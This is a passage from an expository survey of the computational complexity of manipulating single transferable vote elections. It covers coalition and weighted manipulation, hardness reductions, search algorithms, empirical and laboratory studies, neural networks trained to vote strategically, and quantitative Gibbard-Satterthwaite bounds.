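With three candidates, each member of a ten-member coalition has six possible ballots, so the coalition can vote in 6^10, or about 60 million, ways. But STV treats all voters alike, so the result depends only on how many members cast each ranking, which reduces the possibilities to 3,003. In general, with m candidates, a coalition of r members has at most (r + 1)^(m!) possibilities, because each of the m! rankings appears on between 0 and r of its ballots. If m is fixed, this is a fixed power of r + 1, and Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the coalition can find its best ballots in polynomial time.

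With five candidates, however, the exponent is 120. Even a coalition of ten has about 246 trillion possible combinations of ballots, so this argument alone would not help a real coalition much.

Under STV, the coalition can instead go through the possible elimination orders that end with p. For a given order, every candidate meant to survive a round must have more votes than the one meant to be eliminated (or as many, if the tie-break allows it). The coalition commits just enough votes to achieve this. A committed vote stays with its candidate until that candidate is eliminated, and then it is free again. The coalition can leave a free vote undecided until it is needed, because supporting a surviving candidate earlier than necessary does no harm. The order is possible if the coalition never runs out of free votes.

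In the 100-voter election, only two orders end with c:

- If b is to go out first, a and c need one extra vote each. The scores are then 31 for a, 30 for b and 31 for c, with eight votes still free. Candidate b's ballots split evenly, which brings a and c to 46 each, and the eight free votes give c a 54 to 46 win.
- If a is to go out first, b and c need one extra vote each. All 30 of a's ballots then pass to b, who has 61 votes, and c can reach only 39.

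So the coalition succeeds if one member ranks a first and the other nine rank c first. With five candidates there are 24 orders to check. Coleman and Teague gave an algorithm whose running time, for m candidates, n voters and a coalition of r, is proportional to m!(n + mr), according to *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). For five candidates, a million voters and a thousand manipulators, that product is about 120 million, which is a small computation.

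The coalition problem is NP-hard when the number of candidates has no limit, because a coalition can have just one member and Bartholdi and Orlin proved the one-voter problem hard. Similarly, elections where each voter has one vote are a special case of elections where voters can have different numbers of votes. Menton and Singh point out that hardness therefore carries over from the first kind to the second, but not the other way round. Giving voters different numbers of votes can thus make manipulation hard where it would otherwise be easy.

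### Three candidates and a coalition with weights

A ballot of weight w counts as w identical ballots. Shareholders usually have weighted votes, and a parliamentary party whose members always vote together acts like one voter with a large weight. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a weighted coalition can successfully manipulate STV is NP-complete even with only three candidates.

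They reduced from Partition, the number-splitting problem that served earlier as an example of a problem in NP. An instance is a list of whole numbers k_1, k_2, … that add up to 2K, and the question is whether some of them add up to exactly K. The reduction turns the list into an election with candidates a, b and p, in which the coalition wants to elect p. The other voters cast:

- 6K − 1 votes for b, p, a
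- 4K votes for a, b, p
- 4K votes for p, a, b

The coalition has one member of weight 2k_i for each number k_i on the list. Together the members have 4K votes.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, K is 3. The other voters cast 17 votes for b > p > a, 12 for a > b > p and 12 for p > a > b. The coalition's three members have weights 2, 4 and 6. Ranking b first can only hurt p, so each member ranks either a or p first. The table shows every way of dividing their 12 votes between a and p, assuming they all rank b last.

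| Coalition votes for a, p | Scores of a, b, p | Goes out first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 12 | 12, 17, 24 | a | b, by 29 to 24 |
| 2, 10 | 14, 17, 22 | a | b, by 29 to 24 |
| 4, 8 | 16, 17, 20 | a | b, by 29 to 24 |
| 6, 6 | 18, 17, 18 | b | p, by 35 to 18 |
| 8, 4 | 20, 17, 16 | p | a, by 36 to 17 |
| 10, 2 | 22, 17, 14 | p | a, by 36 to 17 |
| 12, 0 | 24, 17, 12 | p | a, by 36 to 17 |

If everyone in the coalition ranks p first, p leads the first round with 24 votes but still loses, because a is eliminated and its 12 ballots pass to b. To make p win, the coalition must keep a from being eliminated first by giving it exactly half of the coalition's votes. That half can come from the member with weight 6 or from the members with weights 2 and 4 together, just as 3 = 1 + 2.

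The general proof works the same way. If some of the numbers add up to K, the matching members rank a first and the rest rank p first. Then a and p have 6K votes each, b is eliminated with 6K − 1, and p wins by 12K − 1 to 6K.

Conversely, suppose p wins. Then a cannot have gone out first, because a's 4K ballots from outside the coalition would have passed to b, giving b at least 10K − 1 of the 18K − 1 votes. So b went out first, which means that a and p each had at least as many votes as b and therefore got at least 2K − 1 votes from the coalition. All the coalition's weights are even, so each got at least 2K. Since the coalition has only 4K votes, each got exactly 2K, and halving the weights on one side gives numbers that add up to K. Doubling the weights rules out a tie with b, so the proof does not depend on the tie-breaking rule.

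If the numbers are 1, 1 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, K is still 3 and the other voters cast the same ballots. The coalition still has 12 votes, but its weights are now 2, 2 and 8. No combination of these adds up to 6, so p cannot win. Twelve voters with one vote each could split six and six, so the only obstacle in this election is that the member with eight votes has to cast them all the same way.

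The proof also relies on the Partition election having only one division of the coalition's votes that works. In the 100-voter election, the coalition could rank candidate a first on one to four of its ballots and still elect c. When many divisions work, a coalition with uneven weights will often find one without much searching.

### Why the weights have to be large

A simple method solves Partition when the numbers are small. It keeps a list of totals, starting with 0. It takes the numbers one at a time and adds each to every total already on the list, dropping repeats and anything above K. If K appears, the answer is yes. The list never holds more than K + 1 totals. For 100 numbers below 1,000, K is less than 50,000, so the method needs at most about five million additions. There are about 1.3 million trillion trillion ways to choose some of the 100 numbers, but most of them lead to the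 same few totals.

This does not contradict the NP-completeness of Partition, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. The time here depends on the size of K, which can be exponentially larger than the number of digits in it. A 30-digit number takes only 30 symbols to write, but with numbers that long, few totals repeat, and the list of totals can grow almost as long as the list of all possible choices.

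The same bookkeeping works for a weighted coalition. With any fixed number of candidates, a program can track how much weight the members considered so far could have given to each ranking. This takes polynomial time if the total weight is at most some fixed power of the number of voters. The three-candidate problem is therefore hard only when the weights are enormous compared with the number of people voting. A billion votes at a shareholders' meeting would not be enough to make it hard, since with three candidates the program's list would have at most about a billion entries. In an ordinary public election everyone has weight one, so the hardness result does not apply.

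Researchers disagree about how much weighted results matter. Conitzer and colleagues argue that many real elections are weighted, and that weights are especially useful when very different kinds of software agents vote together. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* calls large weights a "rather artificial restriction". Menton and Singh consider the unweighted problem a better test of a voting rule, because the result then depends only on the rule, not on how the members' weights fit together.

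### One voter who is unsure about the others

Conitzer and Sandholm also studied weights because they could use the weighted result to show that a single voter with one vote can face a hard problem with only three candidates, if that voter does not know how the others will vote.

In the example with 1, 2 and 3, three blocs of 2, 4 and 6 ordinary voters can replace the coalition. Each bloc picks one of the six rankings at random, and all its voters cast that ballot. Then p has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have elected p. Doubling every number in the election ensures that one extra vote can no longer change the winner, so a manipulator with a single vote can be added without affecting the result. This manipulator can give p a chance of winning exactly when the original numbers split evenly.

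This removes the weights in name only, because the blocs must still be enormous for the problem to be hard, and the description of the election must state each bloc's size as a number. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the input lists every ballot separately. The proof also requires a special kind of uncertainty, in which voters within a bloc agree perfectly. Conitzer and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their results may ease worries about manipulation, since voters often know little about how others will vote. The theorem gives only modest support for this, because voters in ordinary elections do not face such blocs.

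### Preventing a candidate from winning

In the destructive problem, the coalition wants to keep a candidate h from winning. Under many rules this is much easier than the constructive problem of electing a chosen candidate. It is never much harder, because the coalition can solve the constructive problem for each of h's rivals in turn.

Under Borda, Copeland and maximin, for example, the coalition can pick a rival, put that rival first and h last on all its ballots, and see whether h still wins. No other ballots would give the rival a higher score or h a lower one, so if h still wins whichever rival the coalition picks, the coalition cannot stop h. This takes m − 1 counts, one for each rival, and the weights make no difference because all the members vote the same way.

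Under STV, members of a coalition trying to stop a candidate from winning may have to support different rivals. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that this destructive problem is NP-complete for weighted coalitions when there are four candidates. They took the constructive problem with three candidates, in which the coalition tries to elect p, and added a fourth candidate, h. Because h starts with just under half the votes and can lose only to p in the final round, the coalition must get p to that round to stop h.

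In 2003, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm lowered the number of candidates to three in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, again by reducing from Partition. The other voters cast 6K votes for a, h, b, another 6K for b, h, a, and 8K − 1 for h, a, b. The coalition's weights are 2k_i, as before.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, this gives a and b 18 votes each and h 23 before the coalition votes. If h survives the first round, h gains 18 votes from the eliminated candidate and has at least 41 of the 71 votes. The coalition therefore has to eliminate h in the first round by raising both a and b above 23. It can do this only by giving each of them six votes, so that h is eliminated with 23 votes to their 24. If all three members rank a first instead, a has 30 votes, but b is eliminated with 18 and h beats a by 41 to 30.

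With two candidates, each coalition member's best ballot is obvious, so both problems are easy. Under STV, both become hard with three candidates, the smallest number for which either could be hard.

### When preferences are single-peaked

In the 2002 reduction, the majority preferences of the other voters form a cycle, with b preferred to p, p to a, and a to b. If hardness depended on such cycles, it might disappear in elections where the candidates lie on a line and voters' preferences are single-peaked.

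Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, proved that constructive and destructive manipulation of STV by a weighted coalition both remain NP-hard with three or more candidates when votes are single-peaked. The result holds even if the coalition's own ballots must be single-peaked and everyone knows the order of the candidates on the line.

The proof needs only a small change to the 2002 election. The candidates lie on a line in the order a, b, c, and the coalition tries to elect c. The other voters cast 6K − 1 votes for b > c > a, 4K for a > b > c, and 4K for c > b > a. In the 2002 election, the last group ranked a in second place. Now the groups that rank a or c first both rank b second, as single-peaked preferences require.

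For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, an even split of the coalition's votes again gives the outer candidates, a and c, 18 votes each. Candidate b goes out with 17, and c beats a by 35 to 18. Without an even split, a or c goes out first and b wins. The coalition can therefore elect c exactly when it can stop b, so one election is enough to prove both results. When the coalition succeeds, it defeats b, who would have beaten either rival by 35 to 18 in a head-to-head contest and would have won under the median-voter rule.

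Many other hardness results do depend on complicated sets of ballots. In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) showed that a number of NP-hard manipulation problems have polynomial-time algorithms when preferences are single-peaked. They credit Walsh's result with inspiring their search for exceptions, and they found several more. One concerns a rule under which each voter votes against three candidates. With single-peaked preferences, this rule is easy to manipulate with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

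A referee asked why a single-peaked electorate would not simply use a median rule. The reply was that the voting rule is usually fixed in advance, and that nobody can change it just because the voters turn out to be single-peaked.

### The same test for other rules

Conitzer and colleagues compared voting rules by the smallest number of candidates at which manipulation by a coalition of weighted voters becomes NP-complete. The 2002 paper found hardness for several rules but did not always establish the smallest number. The 2003 paper established it and added veto, under which each voter votes against one candidate, and plurality with runoff. The comparison also includes the cup, a knockout tournament of majority contests. In the randomized cup, officials draw the bracket after everyone has voted.

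| Rule | Electing a chosen candidate is hard from | Stopping a candidate is hard from |
|---|---|---|
| STV | 3 candidates | 3 candidates |
| Plurality with runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | 3 | never |
| Veto | 3 | never |
| Copeland | 4 | never |
| Maximin | 4 | never |
| Randomized cup | 7 | open in 2003 |
| Cup with a known bracket | never | never |
| Plurality | never | never |

"Never" means a polynomial-time algorithm works for any number of candidates. Under plurality, every member of the coalition votes for p. Under the cup with a known bracket, the coalition can work up from the first round to find everyone who could win each part of the bracket. Candidate p can win the tournament if p can win one half and beat someone who could win the other. The members can arrange both results with the same votes by ranking everyone in p's half above everyone in the other half.

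The rules that become hard to manipulate only at four or seven candidates are easy with fewer because coalition members never need to cast different ballots. Conitzer and colleagues proved that if a coalition can elect p under Copeland or maximin with three candidates, it can do so with everyone casting the same ballot. The coalition can therefore be treated as one voter with its combined weight, and there are only six ballots to try.

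Under Borda, a coalition's members may have to vote differently from one another even with three candidates. In Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the other voters cast 17 votes for a, b, p and 17 for b, a, p, and the coalition's members have weights 6, 12 and 18. If the members all rank p first, p has 72 points, while a and b have 51 each before counting the members' second places. Splitting the second places evenly brings a and b to 69 each, so p wins. If either gets 24 second-place votes instead of 18, it has 75 points and beats p.

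Conitzer and colleagues conclude that STV and plurality with runoff are the hardest of these rules to manipulate, and that a lower number in the table means a rule is less manipulable. But the number is only the fewest candidates a hard election can have, so it doesn't measure how many elections are hard. The ranking also differs from that of the single-voter problem, where plurality with runoff and Borda are both easy to manipulate. Here both become hard at three candidates, as STV does.

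## Finding a manipulation in practice: algorithms, people and neural networks

These hardness results do not show how long a voter would have to search in an election of ordinary size. In the 24-candidate election built from the exact-cover puzzle, the last voter can choose among about 620 billion trillion ballots. An algorithm that Conitzer and colleagues published in 2007 examines fewer than 200,000 positions in the count to find every candidate this voter could elect. The algorithm requires the voter to know all the other ballots, as Bartholdi and Orlin also assumed.

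### Deciding as late as possible

The algorithm runs the STV count and leaves the manipulator's vote undecided until a round in which that vote could change who is eliminated. Suppose candidate x would be eliminated if the manipulator did not vote. A vote for anyone else leaves x in last place, so only a vote for x can change who is eliminated in that round.

In each round the program does the following:

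1. If the vote is free, find the candidate x who would go out without it.
2. Give x the vote. If x is still last, remove x and keep the vote free.
3. If another candidate y is now last, continue the count in two branches. In one, x goes out and the vote stays free. In the other, y goes out and the vote stays with x.
4. If the vote is already with a candidate, remove whoever is last. The vote becomes free again when the candidate holding it goes out.

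The winners at the ends of the branches are exactly the candidates the voter can elect. The ballot for a branch lists the candidates who received the vote, in order, followed by the winner. It will count for some of them earlier than the program assumed, but this doesn't change who is eliminated, because those candidates survive the earlier rounds anyway.

In the eleven-voter election from the start, a has four votes and b and c have three each before the eleventh ballot is added. Suppose the tie-break removes c. A vote for c would eliminate b instead, so the program branches. If c is eliminated, its three ballots pass to a, who then leads b by 7 to 3, so a wins even if the eleventh vote goes to b. If b is eliminated, its three ballots pass to c, who beats a by 7 to 4 with the eleventh vote. The voter can therefore elect a or c but not b, as the table of all six ballots showed.

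### Where the 1.62 comes from

Let T(k) be the largest number of positions the program may have to examine when k candidates remain and the vote is free, and let T₀(k) be the same number when the vote is with a candidate. A free vote can lead to two branches, each with one candidate fewer, so

T(k) ≤ 1 + T(k − 1) + T₀(k − 1).

While the vote is with a candidate, the program never branches. The most expensive case is the one where that candidate goes out in the very next round and frees the vote:

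T₀(k) ≤ 1 + T(k − 1).

Substituting the second line into the first gives

T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k − 1) + T(k − 2).

Apart from the 2, this is the Fibonacci rule, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. If each extra candidate multiplies the work by x, then x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. The search grows like 1.62^m. For 24 candidates, 1.62^24 is about 10^5, while 24! is about 6 × 10^23. Starting from T(1) = 1 and T(2) = 3, the recurrence also gives exact limits.

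| Candidates | Possible ballots | Most positions to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 19 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 231 |
| 24 | about 6 × 10^23 | 196,416 |
| 40 | about 8 × 10^47 | 433,494,435 |

The work at each position is proportional to n + m. With 24 candidates and 736 voters, the total is at most about 150 million elementary steps, which takes a computer seconds.

Conitzer and colleagues also show that the program can need this many steps. In their example, one voter ranks candidate 1 first, two rank candidate 2 first, and so on up to m voters for candidate m. Everyone else ranks candidate m second. If ties favour the candidate with the lower number, the manipulator can postpone each elimination by exactly one round, so the program branches whenever the vote is free. With three or more candidates, candidate m collects every transferred ballot and wins in every branch.

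In most elections the program branches far less, because a single vote can seldom save a candidate from elimination. Conitzer and colleagues think it unlikely that the vote could do so more than once in a large election.

None of this contradicts the 1991 theorem, because the running time is still exponential in the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, 1.62^100 is close to 10^21. But with such a small base, the running time can stay manageable for the number of candidates in ordinary elections.

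The shortcut depends on having a single manipulator. One voter can save only the candidate in last place, so a round can end in at most two ways. A coalition with many free votes might be able to eliminate any of several candidates, which allows far more elimination orders. Coleman and Teague's method for coalitions tries all of them, so the factor m! appears in its running time. The method works well for five candidates, but for 24 the bound on its running time is more steps than any computer could carry out.

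### Millions of sampled elections

The bound of 1.62^m describes the worst case. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009) measured how much searching a program does in elections not designed to be difficult. Walsh sped up the algorithm by giving it one candidate to elect, so that it abandons a branch as soon as that candidate is eliminated and stops when it finds a branch where the candidate wins.

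In the first set of experiments, voters' rankings were drawn independently, with all m! possible rankings equally likely, a model called impartial culture. The numbers of candidates and voters were powers of two up to 128, with 1,000 elections for each combination. The manipulator tried to elect a candidate picked at random.

The search grew exponentially with the number of candidates, but very slowly. In the curve Walsh fitted to the data, each extra candidate multiplied the work by about 1.008, compared with 1.62 for the theoretical limit. At 128 candidates that limit is above 10^26, but the program still finished easily.

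Real voters resemble one another more than they do under impartial culture, so the second set of experiments used an urn model. The urn starts with one copy of each possible ranking. After a voter draws a ranking, it goes back into the urn with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to draw it. Walsh added enough copies to give the second voter a 50% chance of matching the first. Under this model, the fitted growth factor fell to 1.001.

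Walsh also used two sets of real votes. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. In the other, a faculty hiring committee at the University of California at Irvine cast ten votes on three candidates. To get larger elections, Walsh drew repeatedly from the ten ballots and duplicated candidates, with each voter ordering the duplicates at random. The search again grew much more slowly than 1.62^m.

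Across millions of elections, the program took at most a few minutes, and usually seconds, to find a successful ballot or prove that none existed. Walsh conjectured that finding such a ballot may be easy for a lone voter in any STV election with up to a hundred voters and a hundred candidates.

Researchers had found that, for some other NP-complete problems, adding constraints to random instances made the probability of a solution drop sharply from near one to near zero, and that the hardest instances lay around this drop. For STV, Walsh found that the manipulator's chance of success declined gradually as elections grew, with no cluster of hard cases.

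### Elections the samples miss

Some features of the experiments made the searches short. With four voters and 128 candidates, most candidates are nobody's first choice, and a target picked at random is usually eliminated before the program has branched much. With many voters, one vote rarely changes an elimination. The search takes longest when there are many voters and many candidates, but Walsh notes that the manipulator then has very little chance of changing the result.

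The two real data sets are also small. A 48-candidate election made from the hiring committee's votes contains only three real candidates, each appearing 16 times.

Random sampling would almost never produce an election like the ones in the 1991 proof, where every triple begins with an exact tie. In the version with doubled ballots, which does not depend on the tie-break, the program branches once at every triple, because the vote can save whichever of a_i and ā_i would otherwise be eliminated. For a puzzle with 80 triples and no exact cover, it would have to try all 2^80 combinations of these choices before reporting failure. Stopping when c is eliminated would not help, since c survives all these rounds.

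However, that election has 463 candidates. A smaller puzzle with 18 elements and 15 triples gives an election with 96 candidates, close to the upper end of Walsh's conjecture. Its 15 switches have only 32,768 settings, few enough for a computer to try one by one. This construction becomes difficult only with far more candidates than most voters would be willing to rank. A different construction might be harder with a hundred candidates, and the experiments cannot rule that out.

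The larger gap is that Walsh considered only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, which amounts to giving one manipulator a heavier vote. Under STV, members may need to vote differently, as the coalition of ten did in the earlier 100-voter election. Walsh left open whether finding the right mix of ballots is hard in practice. According to Walsh, Coleman and Teague had found in experiments that fairly small coalitions could change the order of elimination, but that a simple greedy method failed to manipulate most random elections. That failure does not show that manipulation was impossible, or that manipulations would be hard for a better program to find.

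### The ballots a manipulator needs to know

All these programs start from a complete list of the other ballots. Getting that list is a separate problem from using it to find a manipulation.

Finding the winner takes much less information than a full set of rankings. Officials could ask each of the n voters for a first choice and then, whenever a candidate is eliminated, ask that candidate's supporters for their next choice among the remaining candidates. When k candidates remain, the one in last place has at most n/k supporters. With 24 candidates, officials therefore need at most n(1 + 1/24 + 1/23 + … + 1/3) answers, or an average of about 3.3 names per voter instead of 24.

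Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described this procedure in 2005 and showed that voters send at most on the order of n(log m)² bits of information. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang proved in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) that no other procedure can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They credit Ayadi and colleagues (2019) with a version that needs less information in practice, though its worst case is of the same order. Ayadi and colleagues also studied ballots on which voters rank only their top few candidates, which save effort but give a weaker guarantee of electing the same winner as complete rankings.

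A manipulator needs information that the sincere count does not use. In the eleven-voter election, b reaches the final round when everyone votes sincerely, so the second choices of b's supporters don't affect the result. But ranking c first works for the manipulator only because b's supporters rank c second.

Suppose the eleventh voter knows only the first choices of the other ten: four for a, three for b and three for c. If the voter is sincere, c is eliminated. Candidate b then wins if at least two of c's three supporters rank b second, and otherwise a wins. If the voter ranks c first instead, b is eliminated, and c wins only if at least two of b's other three supporters rank c second. The false ballot could therefore prevent a win for a, the voter's last choice, or for b, their favourite. However much computing power the voter has, they can't tell which will happen without more information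 about the second choices.

Some manipulations require much less knowledge. *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2012) defines a trivial manipulation in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the sincere winner ranks the challenger first and the sincere winner last, keeping the other candidates in their true order. Once these voters have agreed on a challenger, each can fill in a ballot without further coordination.

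This strategy is enough in the eleven-voter election, where seven voters prefer c to a. If all seven rank c first, c has an immediate majority. The strategy can fail in the 100-voter election. Suppose the tie for last place removes a, so that b wins under sincere voting. Only c's 40 supporters prefer c to b. If they all rank c first and b last, a is still eliminated and b still wins by 60 to 40. To elect c, one of them has to rank a first, and the group has to know the scores closely enough to see why. Range voting, where voters give each candidate a number of points, also has a trivial strategy, which is to give the challenger the maximum and everyone else the minimum.

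### Neural networks with partial information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a lone manipulator can gain from the kind of information an opinion poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight rules, including STV and the Borda count. The elections had three to six candidates and 5 to 21 voters.

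Each network received two inputs. One was a list of numbers showing how much its voter valued each candidate. The other was one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- how many voters rank each candidate first
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- which candidate in each pair a majority prefers
- the size of each of these majorities
- the order of the majorities by size
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

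The network assigned a probability to each possible ballot, and its vote was the ballot with the highest probability. In training, the correct answers were the ballots that would have served the voter best given everyone else's votes.

Holliday and colleagues then tested each network on thousands of new elections. They measured how much its ballots changed the voter's expected value compared with a sincere ballot, as a fraction of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. A negative score meant that the network's ballots left the voter worse off. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always picks the best response.

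The networks manipulated Borda very successfully, even when their only information was which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. STV was quite resistant to networks with limited information, although an ideal manipulator could gain more under STV than under some of the other rules. Much of STV's resistance in this experiment therefore came from limits on the networks' information and learning rather than from a lack of opportunities to manipulate.

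The mathematics of the two rules may explain the difference. A candidate's Borda score is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to each rival, added up over all the rivals. The sizes of the majorities therefore determine every Borda score, and learning these sizes helped the networks manipulate Borda. None of the six kinds of information determines the full order of elimination under STV. First choices determine which candidate is eliminated first, but not where that candidate's ballots go next. In six-candidate elections, knowing the first choices let the networks profitably manipulate only plurality and, just barely, Borda.

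The most useful information for manipulating STV was who would win under sincere voting. Neural networks given only this information achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under maximin, the same information produced almost no gain or a loss.

Holliday and colleagues found that the most resistant rules overall were maximin and Split Cycle, a newer rule that resolves majority cycles by disregarding the narrowest victory in each, rather than STV. The networks' gains also depended on how the researchers generated the elections. They were largest when voters valued the candidates independently at random, and smallest when voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates.

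The experiments measure how hard it is to learn a good strategy from incomplete information. NP-hardness has almost no effect on the results, because six candidates allow only 720 ballots, and a program that knew the other votes could quickly try them all. Nanson's rule, one of the eight tested, is NP-hard for a lone voter to manipulate when the number of candidates is unlimited, yet the networks learned to benefit from manipulating it in two of the three kinds of elections. Their share of the ideal manipulator's gain shrank as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but the method could not handle more than six. The experiments also left out coalitions and elections where several voters act strategically at once.

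### People in the laboratory

People might fail to manipulate STV because they know too little or because they cannot work out how to use what they know. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010), an early laboratory study, combined the two obstacles. It placed five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Participants were each given a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Four of the 23 sessions included STV, each with 21 voters and four consecutive STV elections.

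The centrist at position 10 would have beaten every other candidate head to head but won none of the 16 STV elections. When the two extreme candidates were eliminated, their ballots passed to the moderates on either side, and the centrist received none. Under approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like, the centrist won 79% of the elections.

Van der Straeten and colleagues measured sincerity under STV by looking at every pair of candidates on every ballot. Voters put about 91% of the pairs in their true order. The share fell from 96% in the first election to about 88% in the last two. The researchers concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is simple, but sincerely when it is as complex as it is under STV.

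But a ballot with five candidates contains ten pairs. A voter who swaps two neighbouring candidates still has nine of the ten in the right order, and one such swap can be enough to manipulate an election. The average would be 91% if almost every voter had made a single swap.

The study also did not try to calculate the best STV ballots. The public counts had revealed only parts of the other participants' rankings, so the study would have had to assume what each participant believed about the rest. The figures therefore do not show how often a participant could have gained by lying, or whether those who missed a chance lacked the information or the skill.

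In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) had each of 104 participants vote with three computerised voters, whose rankings were shown on the screen so that participants did not have to guess them. The participant earned 40 Canadian dollars if a won, 30 for b, 20 for c and, in elections with four candidates, 10 for d. After passing a test on how STV and Borda work, everyone faced the same six sets of ballots under both rules and voted twice on each set.

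The table shows how participants voted on their first attempts. The categories overlap because a sincere ballot or a swap is sometimes also the best ballot.

| Type of ballot | STV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere ballot | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Two favourites swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |

Even the 35.4% may overstate participants' skill, because under STV they cast these same ballots almost as often, 34.4% of the time, in elections where those ballots were not the best choice. Under Borda the corresponding figure was 20.4%, which suggests that participants were responding to the other votes more often than under STV.

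In one of the elections, two of the computerised voters ranked b, a, c and the third ranked c, a, b. Under STV the participant's best ballot is the sincere one, a, b, c. It leaves a and c tied for last place, and because ties are broken at random, a has one chance in four of winning and b wins otherwise. Swapping a and b makes b win for certain. The participant receives 40 dollars if a wins and 30 if b wins, so even a cautious participant has no reason to swap. Yet 56.7% made the swap, and only 25% voted sincerely. Under Borda the best ballot for the same election was a, c, b, which makes a win, and 48.1% found it.

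Dellis and Kröger found that people who could not work out a strategy under STV more often moved their second choice to the top, whether or not it helped, than voted sincerely. This conflicts with the common argument that such voters fall back on sincere voting. Dellis and Kröger point out that the ballots in the 2010 experiment fit the same habit, since voters there reversed about one pair of candidates each on average.

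The participants had at most 24 ballots to compare and only four votes to count, so NP-hardness does not describe the difficulty they faced. A program would have found the best ballot immediately. Two participants chose a best ballot on every first attempt, taking an average of 170 seconds per election under STV and 81 seconds under Borda.

Practice helped under Borda but not under STV. The other three votes were the same on both attempts, yet among participants who found a best ballot on the first, 92% cast one again on the second under Borda, compared with 61% under STV. Participants would have earned more in the STV elections if they had cast the ballots they chose for Borda.

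## How often a manipulation exists: results from 2006 to 2026

A program can find a manipulation only if one exists. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that STV has at least one manipulable profile at each election size, but that could be one among billions. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to measure the share of profiles that are manipulable, usually under impartial culture, where all rankings are equally likely. As the electorate grows, the share that a single voter can manipulate shrinks towards zero, but when coalitions of any size are allowed, the share settles at about 17% with three candidates and 88% with ten.

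### Gibbard-Satterthwaite with numbers

A rule that is almost a dictatorship can have very few manipulable profiles, so a numerical version of the theorem has to take into account how far a rule is from the exceptions. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles at which we would have to change the winner so that nobody can manipulate the rule. For STV with three candidates, ε is about one third, because each candidate wins at about a third of all profiles and the smallest such change is to stop one of them from ever winning.

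In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) pick a profile and a voter at random and replace that voter's ballot with a random one. With three candidates, the voter gains with probability at least Cε^6/n, where C is an extremely small constant. If the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε^2/n, where C′ is a larger constant.

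Their proof uses Arrow's theorem, as Gibbard's did. If false ballots rarely help, then moving a third candidate c up or down the ballots rarely switches the winner between candidates a and b. The rule therefore gives a way to compare candidates in pairs. Each comparison depends almost entirely on how voters order that pair, and the comparisons seldom form a cycle. By a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, only rules close to the known exceptions have these properties.

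Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to neutral rules with four or more candidates in *The Geometry of Manipulation*. In their version, the random change shuffles four neighbouring names on one voter's ballot. They treat profiles as points, join those that differ in one ballot, and group them into regions by winner. Every manipulation crosses a border between regions. They draw paths from the border between one pair of regions to the border between another pair. At least three regions meet somewhere along each path and, by the original theorem, there is a manipulable profile there. Only a limited number of paths can share a manipulable profile, so there must be many such profiles.

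Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement that the rule treat all candidates alike, which STV with a fixed tie-breaking order does not meet. If two voters rank two candidates in opposite orders, swapping their ballots also swaps the candidates' positions. A rule that treats the voters alike must elect the same candidate after the swap, but a rule that treats the candidates alike must elect the other one. A general theorem that Mossel and Rácz quote implies that no rule can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike when the number of voters is divisible by six.

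| Result | Rules covered | A random change succeeds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 candidates | Cε^6/n, or C′ε^2/n if neutral |
| *The Geometry of Manipulation* | 4 or more candidates, neutral | ε^2/(10^9 × n^4 × m^34) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more candidates | ε^15/(10^41 × n^68 × m^167) |

These numbers are far too small to describe a real election. With four candidates and 100 voters there are about 10^138 profiles, so even one manipulable profile is a share of 10^−138. Mossel and Rácz's bound on the share of manipulable profiles is below 10^−272, so at this size it is weaker than the original theorem. They did not try to find the best constants. The bounds matter because they are polynomial. They shrink like a fixed power of n and m, while the number of profiles grows exponentially with n, so in large elections they guarantee far more than one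 manipulable profile.

### What the bounds mean for hardness

With three candidates, a voter has only six ballots to try, so none of this affects how hard a manipulation is to find. The same is true of a result by Xia and Conitzer that Friedgut and colleagues describe, which covers STV directly. It shows that a random change succeeds with probability at least proportional to 1/n, but only for a fixed number of candidates, which also fixes the number of ballots to try.

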